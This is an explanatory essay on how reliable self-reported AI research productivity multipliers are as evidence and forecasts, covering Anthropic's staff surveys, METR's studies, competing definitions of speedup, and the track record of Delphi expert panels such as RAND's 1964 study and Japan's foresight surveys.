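# How reliable expert surveys of AI research productivity and speedup are as forecasts

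## What these surveys ask and what it means for them to be accurate

Surveys of AI research productivity ask respondents, mostly engineers and researchers at AI companies, how much AI tools speed up their own work. Some surveys also include programmers and academics from elsewhere. Respondents usually answer with a productivity multiplier, the factor by which AI raises their output per unit of time, so 2x means twice the output. AI companies, outside evaluators and forecasters use the answers as evidence on whether AI has begun to speed up the development of AI itself.

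In a case from April 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, asked its technical staff how much more productive they were with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, than with no AI at all. The answers averaged about 4x, but this does not mean that AI will improve four times as fast over the next year. In the system card, the document that reports a model's tests and risks, Anthropic estimated that the effect on its overall rate of progress was below 2x, partly because researchers also need computing power to try out ideas at scale. It thought that doubling the rate of progress through staff productivity would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger.

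*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a blog post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, differs from that reading on both whether the survey result is true and what would follow if it were. It estimates that if AI help were really worth as much as having all staff do everything four times as fast, AI progress would run about 1.75 times as fast. The author's median wait for an AI that can take over coding would then fall from four years to about 1.3. But the author doubts the 4x figure and guesses that the true one is nearer 1.55x.

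### Three kinds of claim

A single questionnaire can mix claims that need quite different evidence. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) suggest questions that companies could ask their researchers. These include the percentage by which AI tools speed up a given task, the hours the tools save each week, and how much faster the researchers expect AI progress to be over the next six months because of the tools. Answers about speed and hours are self-reports, which are people's own unmeasured estimates of how much AI changes their work. The answer to the six-month question is a forecast, an expectation about a result not yet known. It concerns the AI progress speedup, the factor by which AI capabilities improve faster than they would without AI's help in research. No researcher can observe that factor in their own work.

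A self-reported speedup is hard to check. An engineer who answers "2x" is comparing her actual month with how it would have gone if she had done her job without AI, which nobody observed. She can remember how long similar work took her in 2023, but she has more experience now, the tasks have changed, and she may be picking tasks that suit the tools.

A randomised trial gets around the problem by randomly choosing which people or tasks go without AI, which provides the missing comparison. The trial gives an average for the group but not any one person's true multiplier, so it can show that people overestimate AI's help on average without showing who does. The evaluation non-profit METR (2026) notes that people in its early-2025 study overestimated AI's effect on their time by an average of 40 percentage points.

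Without a trial, the checks on survey answers are weaker. In a later survey of 349 technical workers, METR asked about the same gain in several wordings and found moderate agreement between the answers. It conceded that this was little help in testing whether the perceptions matched reality, since a person can be consistently wrong. Output counts are another possible check, although research output does not rise in proportion to the amount of code. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From that figure, Kwa (2026) argues that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's total output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. That is a strong assumption, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the modelling.

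A forecast can be tested once its date arrives, but only if someone measures what it predicted. METR's survey used the same wording for three dates, and the median respondent recalled a gain of 1.3x for March 2025, estimated 2x for March 2026 and expected 2.5x for March 2027. METR would like to survey the same people again and compare their forecasts with what they then report. That would be useful, but it would test whether people can predict their own later impressions. Respondents who overestimated AI's help by the same factor in both years would look like perfect forecasters, even though both answers were too high. A stronger test would compare forecasts with an outcome that doesn't depend on respondents' impressions, such as the result of a trial or a score on a fixed benchmark.

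Observation can only partly check claims about AI progress speedup. Anyone with enough test scores can chart how fast models improve. Anthropic does this by combining many benchmarks into one index, fitting one line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, and dividing the later slope by the earlier one. With Mythos Preview included, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the company placed the break between the lines. Ratios in this range count against a claim that the pace was unchanged.

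To explain the steeper slope, Anthropic interviewed the people involved and credited human research for the gains it could identify. It also pointed out that any AI help reflected in the slope up to Mythos Preview had to come from earlier models, so the chart gave no evidence yet of what Mythos Preview itself would contribute.

Seven months later, however, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, according to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The doubling is estimated from benchmark data, but the estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4x when other companies' models are included. The 80%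 figure depends on a judgment about how fast Anthropic would have moved without AI, which, like the engineer's month without AI, can't be observed.

People confuse productivity with progress, even when a safety commitment depends on the difference. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out precautions for more capable models, had a threshold for AI that could compress two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace at which AI capabilities improve or researchers' productivity. In April 2026 Anthropic reworded the policy to specify capabilities. If staff output had doubled that spring, the company would have met the threshold under the productivity reading but, by its own estimates, been far short of it under the capabilities reading.

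### Percentages and multipliers

Some of the disagreement between surveys is arithmetic. The multiplier for a task is the time it takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. If AI cuts the time by a fraction *s*, the multiplier is 1/(1 − *s*). The table uses a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Statement | Minutes with AI | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| "20% less time" | 80 | 1.25x |
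| "50% less time" | 50 | 2x |
| "a 100% gain in output" | 50 | 2x |
| "75% less time" | 25 | 4x |
| "a 300% gain in output" | 25 | 4x |
| "19% more time" | 119 | about 0.84x |

Chan and colleagues use the phrase "percentage speed-up" in a sample question, which makes it unclear which of these scales a respondent has in mind. The difference is small for an answer of 20%, which means either 1.25x (less time) or 1.2x (more output), but an answer of 80% means either 5x or 1.8x. Questions about hours saved are also ambiguous, though less so. Someone who works 40 hours and says that AI saves ten may mean that this week's work would otherwise have taken 50 hours (1.25x), or that a job that used to take 40 hours now takes 30 (1.33x).

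High multipliers are also sensitive to small errors in the estimated time saved. Cutting a task's time by 85% is a 6.7x speedup and cutting it by 95% is a 20x speedup, but few people can tell from memory whether a task took about a seventh or a twentieth of the time it would have taken otherwise. The largest answers in any survey are therefore likely to be the least exact, even from careful respondents.

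Percentage points can also hide the size of an error. Suppose a developer believes that AI cut her time by 20% when it actually added 19%. The gap is 39 percentage points, close to the average that METR found in its early study. In terms of speed, she believes AI made her 1.25x as fast, when it actually made her 0.84x as fast. She has overestimated her output with AI by a factor of about 1.5 and mistaken a slowdown for a speedup.

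### Bias, random error, calibration and scoring

Bias is how far the answers are too high or too low on average, and random error is how much they vary around that average. For multipliers, it makes sense to measure both on a logarithmic scale, so that an estimate of double the true value counts as the same size of error as an estimate of half.

Suppose a trial shows that AI gives a team a gain of 1.5x, and three members had guessed 2x, 3x and 4.5x. Dividing each guess by the true gain and taking the base-2 logarithm gives errors of 0.42, 1 and 1.58 doublings. The average error, 1 doubling, is the team's bias. Subtracting that average from each error leaves random errors of −0.58, 0 and +0.58. A guess of 0.75x would also be off by one doubling, but downwards. Subtracting the true gain from each guess instead would give the 3x guess an error of 1.5 and the 0.75x guess an error of only 0.75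 in size, which would favour people who guess low.

The geometric mean, which Anthropic used for its 4x figure, follows the same reasoning by averaging the logarithms. METR thinks people's errors in these surveys are plausibly multiplicative, which would justify using the geometric mean, but says the right summary is not obvious. No average removes a bias that the respondents share.

Forecasters are calibrated when their stated confidence matches how often they turn out to be right, so about 80% of the events they give an 80% chance happen. Judging this takes many forecasts, because one miss at 80% proves very little. A forecaster can also be calibrated but useless, for instance by giving the long-run average every time. Most productivity surveys ask for a single number with no confidence attached, so their answers can't be tested for calibration in this strict sense. A survey that tested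 it would have to ask for something like a range that the respondent is 80% sure contains the true value. When evaluators complain that staff answers are poorly calibrated, they generally seem to be using the term more loosely to mean that the answers don't match measured effects.

A scoring rule uses a formula known in advance to turn a forecast and its outcome into a number. The best-known rule for probabilities is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance that next year's trial will find a gain above 1.5x scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it does and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster who says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

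Under this rule, she also minimizes her expected penalty by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes 80%, reporting 80% gives an expected penalty of 0.16, while reporting either 100% or 60% gives 0.20.

Both kinds of score require an observed outcome. A forecast's outcome can be observed later, but a self-report about last month has no outcome to check against unless someone set up a comparison at the time.

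### Who uses the answers, and why anyone asks

Companies cite staff surveys in their risk reports to argue that their models are not yet close to automating research, as Anthropic did in February 2026. METR (2026) reviewed that report and agreed that catastrophic risk from such automation was very low, but based its agreement on other evidence. It thought the survey showed little about the level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and the known problems with answers of this kind.

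By August the margin had narrowed. Anthropic described its research as significantly faster because of AI but not yet twice as fast, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. When a company is that close to a threshold, a staff survey that is off by a factor of two can give the wrong answer about whether the company has crossed it.

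Evaluators also rely partly on such answers. For its autumn assessment, METR combined employee surveys and about 15 interviews with data on model performance, computing power and staffing. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot simply check the harder data. Forecasters are in an even worse position. As the Redwood Research post shows, a believable multiplier from inside a company can shift their forecast dates by years.

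The case for surveys is mostly practical. METR calls them cheap, broad and straightforward to run inside AI companies, and Chan and colleagues note that most organisations already have the means to run them. Trials cost far more, and METR expects the cost to rise because work without AI takes longer and longer compared with work done with it. Benchmarks are easy to repeat, but it is hard to infer an effect on real research from a benchmark score. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers at the companies also see things that outsiders cannot, but warns that their impressions sometimes mislead.

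Surveys matter most for models that the public cannot use. Outsiders cannot test these models, but a company can survey its staff within days of giving them access. Redwood Research considered the 4x figure about the only direct public evidence of how much Mythos Preview was speeding up work at Anthropic, and complained that Anthropic had not published the survey question or how long people spent answering it.

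## Why one person can truthfully give three different multipliers

The survey wording matters because even someone who knows exactly how AI has changed her work can truthfully give more than one multiplier. AI speeds up some tasks far more than others, and people change which tasks they do in response. Her speedup on the tasks she used to do can therefore differ from her speedup on the tasks she does now, and both can differ from the change in the value of her work.

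Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, a technical note from METR, compare three multipliers:

- The old-task gain is the time a person's pre-AI tasks took without AI, divided by the time the same tasks would take with it.
- The value gain is the value of what she now produces in a given time, divided by the value of what she produced in that time before AI.
- The speed gain is the time her present tasks would take without AI, divided by the time they take with it. Her present tasks are everything in her current working day, including work that AI doesn't touch.

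Under certain assumptions, the old-task gain is at most the value gain, which is at most the speed gain.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher works ten hours a day, nine on task A and one on task B. One unit of either task takes an hour, so she completes 9 units of A and 1 of B. AI then makes B ten times faster but doesn't speed up A.

Suppose also that the value of her day is A^0.9 × B^0.1, a type of formula economists call Cobb-Douglas. To get the most value, she will split her time in proportion to the exponents, however fast each task is. So she still spends nine hours on A and one on B, and now completes 9 units of A and 10 of B.

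Her old tasks took 10 hours. With AI, the 9 units of A still take 9 hours and the unit of B takes 0.1, for a total of 9.1. The old-task gain is 10/9.1, or about 1.10x.

Her day used to be worth 9^0.9 × 1^0.1 and is now worth 9^0.9 × 10^0.1. The first factor cancels, so the value gain is 10^0.1, or about 1.26x.

Without AI, her current tasks would take 9 hours for A and 10 hours for B, or 19 hours in all. With AI they take 10 hours, so the speed gain is 19/10, or 1.9x.

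All three figures are correct. If she reports 1.9x and a colleague in the same position reports 1.10x, they still agree about what AI does for them.

### Why the order holds

Cunningham and Whitfill assume that a person divides a fixed amount of time among tasks to get the most value, that AI makes no task slower, and that the person knows how much AI speeds up each task. To compare the ratios, they also assume that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much.

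A unit of each task takes *t* hours without AI and *t′* hours with it. She completed *x* units of each task before AI and completes *x′* now. Summing over tasks, the old-task gain is Σ*tx* / Σ*t′x*, and the speed gain is Σ*tx′* / Σ*t′x′*, which differs only in using the current quantities.

With AI, the researcher could do her old mix of tasks in 9.1 hours and use the spare time to do about 10% more of everything, which would give her 1.10 times the old value. She would only choose a different mix if it were at least as good, so her value gain can't be below 1.10x.

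The upper limit comes from a choice she turned down before AI. Her present mix would have taken 19 hours then, so in a ten-hour day she could have done 10/19 of it, for 10/19 of its present value. She preferred her old mix, which must therefore have been worth at least that much. So her present work is worth at most 19/10 of her old work. (In this example the rejected day would have been worth about a third less than the one she chose.)

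Economists know this result from measuring the cost of living. The time each task takes corresponds to a price, and the set of tasks corresponds to a shopping basket. A Laspeyres price index uses the basket people bought before prices changed, and a Paasche index uses the one they bought afterwards. Konüs showed that the true change in the cost of living lies between the two indexes if people would keep buying goods in the same proportions as they grew richer.

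Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, imagines a machine that turns lead into gold and cuts the price of gold by 99%. People spend almost nothing on gold beforehand, so the machine saves them almost nothing on their old shopping basket. If they later spend 1% of their income on cheap gold, their new basket would cost about twice their income at the old prices. The machine hasn't made them twice as rich, because most of that gold replaces steel or bronze that would have done nearly as well.

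How far apart the multipliers lie depends on how readily one task can stand in for another. Cunningham gives a formula for the value gain when AI speeds up a share *s* of a person's original working time by a factor β:

value gain = ((1 − *s*) + *s* × β^(ε−1))^(1/(ε−1))

Here ε is the elasticity of substitution, which is near zero when tasks are useful only in fixed proportions and large when they are interchangeable. Cobb-Douglas is the case where ε approaches 1. The table applies the formula to the researcher above.

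| How A and B combine | Hours on B with AI | Old-task gain | Value gain | Speed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed proportions | 0.1 | 1.10x | 1.10x | 1.10x |
| Cobb-Douglas | 1 | 1.10x | 1.26x | 1.9x |
| Closer substitutes (ε = 2) | 5.3 | 1.10x | 1.9x | 5.7x |

The AI is equally good in every row. When the tasks are closer substitutes, the researcher moves more than half her day to B. Her value gain rises, but her speed gain rises much more. Cunningham guesses that the tasks language models speed up are mostly substitutes for other work, which would put many users nearer the bottom row.

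The choice of definition also matters more as AI improves, even if people report their experience just as accurately, because a larger speedup widens the gap between the multipliers. METR gives the example of an engineer who splits her time between documents and pull requests (proposed changes to code), with equal weights. If AI makes pull requests twice as fast, the old-task gain is 1.33x and the speed gain is 1.5x. If AI makes them five times as fast, the old-task gain is 1.67x, the value gain is 2.24x and the speed gain is 3x.

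A multiplier calculated from shares of time depends on whether those shares describe the working day with AI or the day before it. Suppose a researcher says that AI makes her four times as fast on half of her work. If she means half of her present eight-hour day, that day's work would have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours without AI, a gain of 2.5x. If she means half of the eight-hour day she worked before AI, that day's work now takes 1 + 4 = 5 hours, a gain of 1.6x.

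### Cadillac tasks

The speed gain is most misleading when AI speeds up work that a person would never have done before. METR calls such work "Cadillac tasks". Cunningham imagines a technology that cuts the price of a Cadillac to that of a Toyota without changing the price of other cars. A Toyota driver who switches now has a car that she could not have afforded before, but the switch may be worth much less to her than the old difference in price.

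In an example from METR, an academic spends four hours of a 40-hour week building a small website with AI. Building it by hand would have taken 30 times as long, or 120 hours. Her other 36 hours are unchanged, so her speed gain is (36 + 120)/40, or 3.9x.

For her value gain to be that high, the website would have to be worth 120 hours of her usual work. Before AI, she could have built it in 120 hours but didn't think it was worth the time. Now that it takes her four hours, it is presumably worth at least four hours of other work. If it is worth eight, her value gain is 44/40, or 1.1x.

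Cunningham and Whitfill point out that for tasks like this the speed gain can exceed the value gain by any factor. One of them started building personal apps with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, only once the model could produce a working app in one go. Each app would once have taken him months, so the gain felt enormous. But he had built almost none before, which they take as evidence that the apps weren't worth much to him. They also suggest that Cadillac tasks partly explain why workers report feeling 2 to 10 times as productive while national productivity grows modestly.

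There is some evidence that people often use AI for work they wouldn't otherwise have done. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR divided that by the time the staff member spent. The resulting multipliers ranged from about 1.5x to 13x across the seven people. But when METR checked eight of one person's pull requests by hand, 3.5 of them were things that person wouldn't have done without AI, and these made up about 47% of the estimated time. In an Anthropic survey that METR cites, staff reported that 27% of their Claude-assisted work wouldn't otherwise have happened. METR therefore treats its figures as a soft upper limit on the true gain. Eight pull requests from one person are too few to show how large the overstatement usually is.

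Starting from old tasks doesn't always solve the problem. METR discusses an estimate by Tamkin and McCrory (2025) that the Claude chatbot raises productivity by about 17%. They took the tasks listed in a US database of occupations, found that people regularly used Claude for about 11% of them, weighted by wages, and assumed that the fivefold speedup seen in Claude conversations applied to all work in those task categories. But the categories are broad. A translator may save 80% of the time on the paragraphs she gives to Claude because she picks the ones it handles well. METR thinks the 17% is probably too high for this reason, even though a figure based on old tasks should in theory be too low.

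### From one person to a company

Redwood Research, in its post on Anthropic's 4x survey result, separates four things that "4x productivity" could mean for a whole company:

- Serial labour acceleration is the factor by which all staff would have to speed up at everything they do, with no AI, for the company to be as productive as it is with AI.
- Parallel labour acceleration is the factor by which the company would have to multiply its staff, again with no AI, to be as productive. The extra people have similar skills and knowledge to the present ones.
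- Acceleration of current work is how many times longer last week's work would have taken without AI.
- The share of work done by AI is a fraction, such as the proportion of lines of code that AI writes.

Acceleration of current work is the speed gain across a whole company, including on Cadillac tasks. Serial labour acceleration is closer to the value gain, because the hypothetical faster staff could choose the tasks that made sense without AI. The two multipliers are equal if doubling the amount of everything doubles its value.

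For the researcher in the worked example to report a speed gain of 4x, AI would have to make task B 31 times faster, since 0.9 + 0.1 × 31 = 4. Her value gain would then be 31^0.1, or about 1.4x. For a value gain of 4x, AI would have to make B more than a million (4^10) times faster.

Anthropic's 4x and Redwood Research's guess of about 1.55x for serial labour acceleration are about as far apart as the 4x and 1.4x in this example, so the two estimates may conflict less than they seem to. METR suspects that people who answer Anthropic's surveys are thinking of their present tasks. But the weights in the example are arbitrary, and outsiders can't confirm this explanation without seeing the survey question.

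Serial and parallel acceleration differ because extra people are a poor replacement for extra speed. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains that a firm with twice the inputs can at least make twice as many of the same goods. But two research teams that make the same discovery have achieved little more than one team would. Members of larger teams also have to divide up the work and wait for each other's results. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, therefore treat the number of researchers and the time they have to work as separate quantities when they compare imaginary AI companies.

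Suppose, for illustration, that multiplying the staff by *N* helps as much as speeding everyone up by the square root of *N*. A parallel acceleration of 4x would then help as much as a serial acceleration of 2x, and matching a serial acceleration of 4x would take 16 times the staff.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a 10x serial gain as a time-warp bubble in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. Cotra argues from METR's autumn assessment that labour at Anthropic may be sped up by about that much, and says this fits surprisingly well with staff's informal reports of about 12x. The match is good evidence only if staff meant something like the speedup in her bubble. If they meant how much longer their current work would take without AI, a 12x report could be consistent with a far smaller serial gain.

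The share of work done by AI is even harder to convert into a productivity multiplier. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (October 2025) guesses that engineers would gain less than 2x if AI wrote 90% of the code, not the 10x that the share alone might suggest, because AI lets people generate large amounts of code with very little value. For example, an engineer who used to write 100 lines a day might now write 20 while AI writes 180. AI's share is 90%, but the total has only doubled, and if half of the new total is scripts that nobody needed, her useful output hasn't changed.

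Hours worked by AI agents have the same weakness. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August interactive agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Human attention had become the bottleneck, and even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. The six-to-one ratio measures how much the company uses agents, and it would rise just as much if the agents' work were useless.

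### When the order fails

The inequality depends on people using their time well. Suppose AI makes task B ten times faster, as before, but the researcher enjoys using AI so much that she spends five hours a day on B. She now completes 5 units of A and 50 of B, so her speed gain is (5 + 50)/10, or 5.5x. But the value of her day has fallen to about 0.87 times what it was before AI, below the old-task gain of 1.10x, so she could truthfully report a large speedup while producing less value.

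People can also misjudge where AI helps and give it the wrong tasks. Others want to learn how to use AI, so they spend time on tasks where it doesn't yet save any. METR notes that if such motives change people's schedules enough, the speed gain could fall below the old-task gain.

Changes in quality can break the order in either direction. If AI also makes everything the researcher delivers twice as good, her value gain is about 2.5x, but comparing hours alone still gives 1.9x. If the work gets worse, the value gain may drop below 1.10x. Quality changes complicate trials as well as surveys. In a February update on its developer trials, METR (2026) reported that some participants had switched to types of task that suited AI agents, and that some noticed a difference in the quality of the finished work.

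Diminishing returns can also make the multipliers differ. Suppose that doing twice as much of everything raises the value of a day's work by only 23%. The researcher's output is then worth about 7% more than before AI, which is less than the old-task gain. She would still need about 12.6 hours to match it without AI, so if asked how many hours equally valuable work would take, her answer would still imply 1.26x.

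### Which wording gives which quantity

The table shows the answers the researcher in the original example should give to differently worded questions if she understands each one and makes no mistakes.

| Wording | Quantity | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster could you now do the work you did before AI? | Old-task gain | 1.10x |
| How long would you need, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's? | Value gain | 1.26 months |
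| What fraction of last month's value would you have delivered without AI? | Value gain, inverted | 0.79 |
| How much faster would you have to be at everything, without AI, to be as productive? | Serial labour acceleration | 1.26x |
| How many copies of you, without AI, would your team need to replace you? | Parallel labour acceleration | 1.26 or more |
| How much longer would last month's work have taken without AI? | Speed gain | 1.9x |
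| How many times faster did you finish the tasks you used AI for? | Speed gain on AI-assisted tasks only | 10x |

METR's survey of 349 people used the wordings about equally valuable work, the fraction of value and the number of copies. The median answer was 3x for speed and 1.4x to 2x for value. For the transcript analysis, METR asked staff only about the work they had done with Claude Code that day, which corresponds to the last row.

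The table leaves out the question "How much more productive are you with AI?" because it has no single correct answer. The researcher could defend anything from 1.10x to 1.9x, and 10x if she thought only of the tasks where she uses AI. When respondents interpret the question differently, their average answer partly reflects those interpretations. The average can also rise from one year to the next, even if the value of their work hasn't changed, because more of them have started to think about their newest tasks when they answer.

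## How Delphi panels and other expert estimates of technology have fared

Experts have been giving dates and numbers for the future of technology for more than 60 years, so many of their forecasts can now be checked. They estimated when something would happen or how much a quantity would change, and AI companies now ask their staff similar questions. Some of the older exercises collected separate estimates. Others used the Delphi method, in which anonymous experts answer in rounds and may revise their answers after seeing the group's.

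### How a Delphi panel works

The RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute that did much of its work for the US military, developed the method in the 1950s. It was meant to draw on the knowledge of a committee without the social pressures of a meeting, where dominant members can sway the rest and few people like to retract an opinion in public. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, describe the classical procedure:

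1. The organiser chooses a panel and asks each member, by questionnaire, which developments matter. Members don't learn who gave which answer.
2. The organiser merges the suggestions into one list and asks everyone for a number on each item, such as the year by which it has a 50% chance of happening.
3. The organiser sends back the median and the quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers. Members whose answers lie outside the quartiles may have to give reasons, which the others see without a name attached.
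4. Members answer again, and the cycle repeats until the answers are fairly stable.
5. The median or mean of the last round becomes the panel's forecast, and every member's answer counts equally.

Panellists may stop changing their answers between rounds even though they still disagree. If two groups have good reasons for different dates, Rowe and Wright think it would be a mistake to hold more rounds in the hope of forcing a consensus. They think three rounds of numerical questions are generally enough, partly because members drop out. Most organisers simplify the procedure by writing the questions themselves, and many leave out the panellists' reasons for their answers.

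### The 1964 study and its dates

The best-known early Delphi study is *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, which Gordon and Helmer published at RAND in 1964. They ran six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. Of about 150 people they approached, 82 answered at least one questionnaire, and 42 of those were RAND staff or consultants. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart.

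One item was the correction of hereditary defects by modifying genes. The science panel's first median estimate was 1993, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1982 to 2033. After feedback and some rewording, the median moved to 2000 and the range narrowed to 1989–2015. Gordon and Helmer then relayed a minority's objection that doctors would have to intervene in the embryo, which would take much longer or prove impossible. The median stayed at 2000, and the range narrowed to 1990–2010.

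Gordon and Helmer had no outcomes to compare with these dates, but most of the dates have now passed.

| Forecast | Panel's median or date (middle half) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Global satellite communication | 1968 (1967–1970) | Achieved in 1969 |
| Correction of some hereditary defects through genes | 2000 (1990–2010) | First clear success of gene therapy reported in 2000 |
| World population in 1984 | 4.3 billion | About 4.8 billion |
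| World population in 2000 | 5.1 billion | About 6.1 billion |
| Permanent base on the Moon | By 1984 | None |
| Controlled thermonuclear power | 1986 (1980–2000) | No power plant by 2000 |
| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 (1983–2000) | Not achieved |
| People on Mars | By 2000 | None |

These are prominent examples, not a random sample, so they don't give a success rate. The space panel gave very narrow ranges for events due within 15 years. Gordon and Helmer attributed this to the firm timetable that the specialists expected to keep. Governments then lost interest in paying for the later stages. The specialists may have judged the engineering well, but their dates also depended on budgets, which they had no special knowledge of.

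The population panel made a different mistake by expecting growth to slow. The middle half of its members' forecasts lay entirely below a plain extrapolation of past growth. They expected about two billion more people by 2000, but the population grew by about three billion.

A panel's agreement can grow while its accuracy falls, as happened with a question about machine intelligence. Gordon and Helmer asked their automation panel when a machine would be able to comprehend standard IQ tests and score above 150. In the third round the median answer was 1995, and the middle half of answers ran from 1985 to 2025. Gordon and Helmer then explained that "comprehend" meant the ability to respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. In the last round the median moved to 1990 and the middle half narrowed to 1984–2000. No machine could do this in 2000. Language models that can answer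 such questions arrived in the 2020s, near the end of the panel's third-round range but outside its final one.

Across the repeated questions, the final quartile range was typically about five-eighths as wide as the earlier one. But a quartile range measures how much panelists disagree, not how unsure they are. If every panelist answered "1990, give or take 30 years", the range would be zero.

Gordon and Helmer came closer to measuring uncertainty when they asked three panels for the dates by which each event had a 50% and a 90% chance of happening. The 90% date was typically 1.8 times as far away as the 50% date. On that pattern, thermonuclear power, with a median forecast of 22 years ahead, would have been 90% likely by about 2004, and the Moon base by 2000 at the latest. Neither happened by those dates. Two misses, especially two chosen with hindsight, can't establish an error rate, but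 such misses should be rare at 90% confidence.

The two researchers acknowledged the study's faults. They thought perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous, and regretted asking for a single date for things that develop gradually. Panel membership changed between rounds, and they wished they had pressed people with minority views harder for their reasons. They did not claim that the predictions were reliable, only that considered opinions were a better basis for planning than unspoken hunches. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting* (1977), a paper from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, later defended such work on similar grounds, arguing that a forecast can be useful despite its uncertainty if it helps planners tell genuine uncertainty from the avoidable kind. This is a fair defence of running such a study, but it gives no reason to trust the median date.

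### Whether the rounds improve accuracy

The RAND study had no comparison group, so it couldn't show whether the rounds had helped. Experiments can test this if the organisers know the right answers or soon will. Rowe and Wright reviewed such experiments in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). They found that Delphi beat a simple average of separate answers in 12 studies, did worse in two and tied in two.

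The breakdown in their 2001 chapter makes the 12 look weaker. Only five found significant gains in accuracy over the rounds, and two of those five may have used the same data. In another five, Delphi was better more often than not, or by a margin too small to be statistically significant. The remaining two found a benefit only under some conditions. In one, computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate on questions about their own fields and less accurate on other questions. In the other, panels got better at predicting when an event would happen but not whether it would.

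In a 1973 experiment by Gustafson and colleagues, Delphi panels' final answers were less accurate than their first answers on seven of eight items.

Fewer studies compared Delphi with face-to-face groups. Rowe and Wright list five in which Delphi was more accurate, one in which the face-to-face groups did slightly better, and two with no clear difference. In a ninth, by Brockhoff, Delphi groups did better on almanac questions, which ask for facts that can be looked up, but worse on forecasts. The forecasting questions may simply have been harder. Still, much of the evidence for Delphi comes from questions about known facts, which is a problem for a forecasting method.

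Most of the participants were also students. Someone who doesn't know the diameter of Jupiter has good reason to move towards the group's average, but the others are guessing as well. Rowe and Wright compare such tests to racing a Pekinese against a cat to find out whether dogs are faster. They believe that real experts who exchange reasons might gain more than the experiments suggest, which is plausible, but the experiments can't confirm it. The editors' *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, published with the 1999 review, also noted that validation studies were few and often left out the relevant conditions.

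Sackman's earlier *Delphi Critique* (1975) went further, concluding that the usual practice fell short of many professional standards for experiments and opinion questionnaires. Rowe and Wright accept much of the complaint that early work was sloppy. They argue only that Delphi is probably a little better than averaging, and that the improvement may not always justify the time and cost.

### Agreement without knowledge

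Panels nearly always converge, and it is tempting to read this as progress towards the truth. Whether it is depends on who moves.

Experts' answers can draw closer together whether their average becomes more accurate, becomes less accurate or stays the same. Suppose three experts estimate the date of an event that will happen in 2010. They answer 2010, 2030 and 2040, so the average is about 2027. If all three move halfway towards the average, the spread halves but the average doesn't change. If only the two who are wrong move halfway, the average improves to about 2024. If only the one who is right moves halfway, it worsens to about 2029.

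Rowe and Wright's 1996 experiment found some evidence that Delphi groups move toward the right answer because people with more accurate first answers change them less. Another theory is that the least confident people change their answers most. That would help only if more confident people also knew more, and studies disagree about whether they do.

The kind of feedback also matters. In the same experiment, some participants saw the group's means and medians, some saw other people's reasons without any averages, and some answered again with no feedback. Those who saw reasons changed their answers least, but their changes tended to make them more accurate. The larger changes in the other two conditions did not. A panel member who sees a median learns where the majority stands but no new facts about the question, so moving towards it may be little more than conformity.

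Two other studies compared ordinary Delphi groups with people who reconsidered their answers without any feedback. The feedback either added nothing or made the answers worse. Some of Delphi's advantage over a single round may therefore come from reconsidering, which a surveyor could ask people to do without showing them anyone else's answer.

Answers also converge outside the laboratory. In *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, Yokoo and Koshiba examined a large Japanese Delphi survey and found that repeating the questions brought answers closer together, especially on dates. For around a fifth of the topics, the predicted date shifted later by two or three years. This shift does not show whether the later dates were more accurate.

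### Japan's technology foresight surveys

Japan has the longest record of Delphi panels. Since 1971 its government has surveyed experts about every five years on which technologies will arrive over the next 30 years. The first five surveys, up to 1992, each covered between 644 and 1,149 topics and drew between 1,316 and 2,482 responses. Experts answered twice, seeing a summary of the first round before the second. The invitation to the twelfth survey (2024), from Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), lists about 836 topics, with forecasts running to 2055.

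*Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) reports that about 70% of the topics in the first five surveys had been at least partly realized by the end of 2009. Twelve expert panels that NISTEP had set up for its ninth survey discussed the old topics and sorted them into "fully realized", "partially realized" and "not realized". "Partially realized" covered topics where only some elements had been achieved, and topics that had been achieved on one reading of the wording but not on another.

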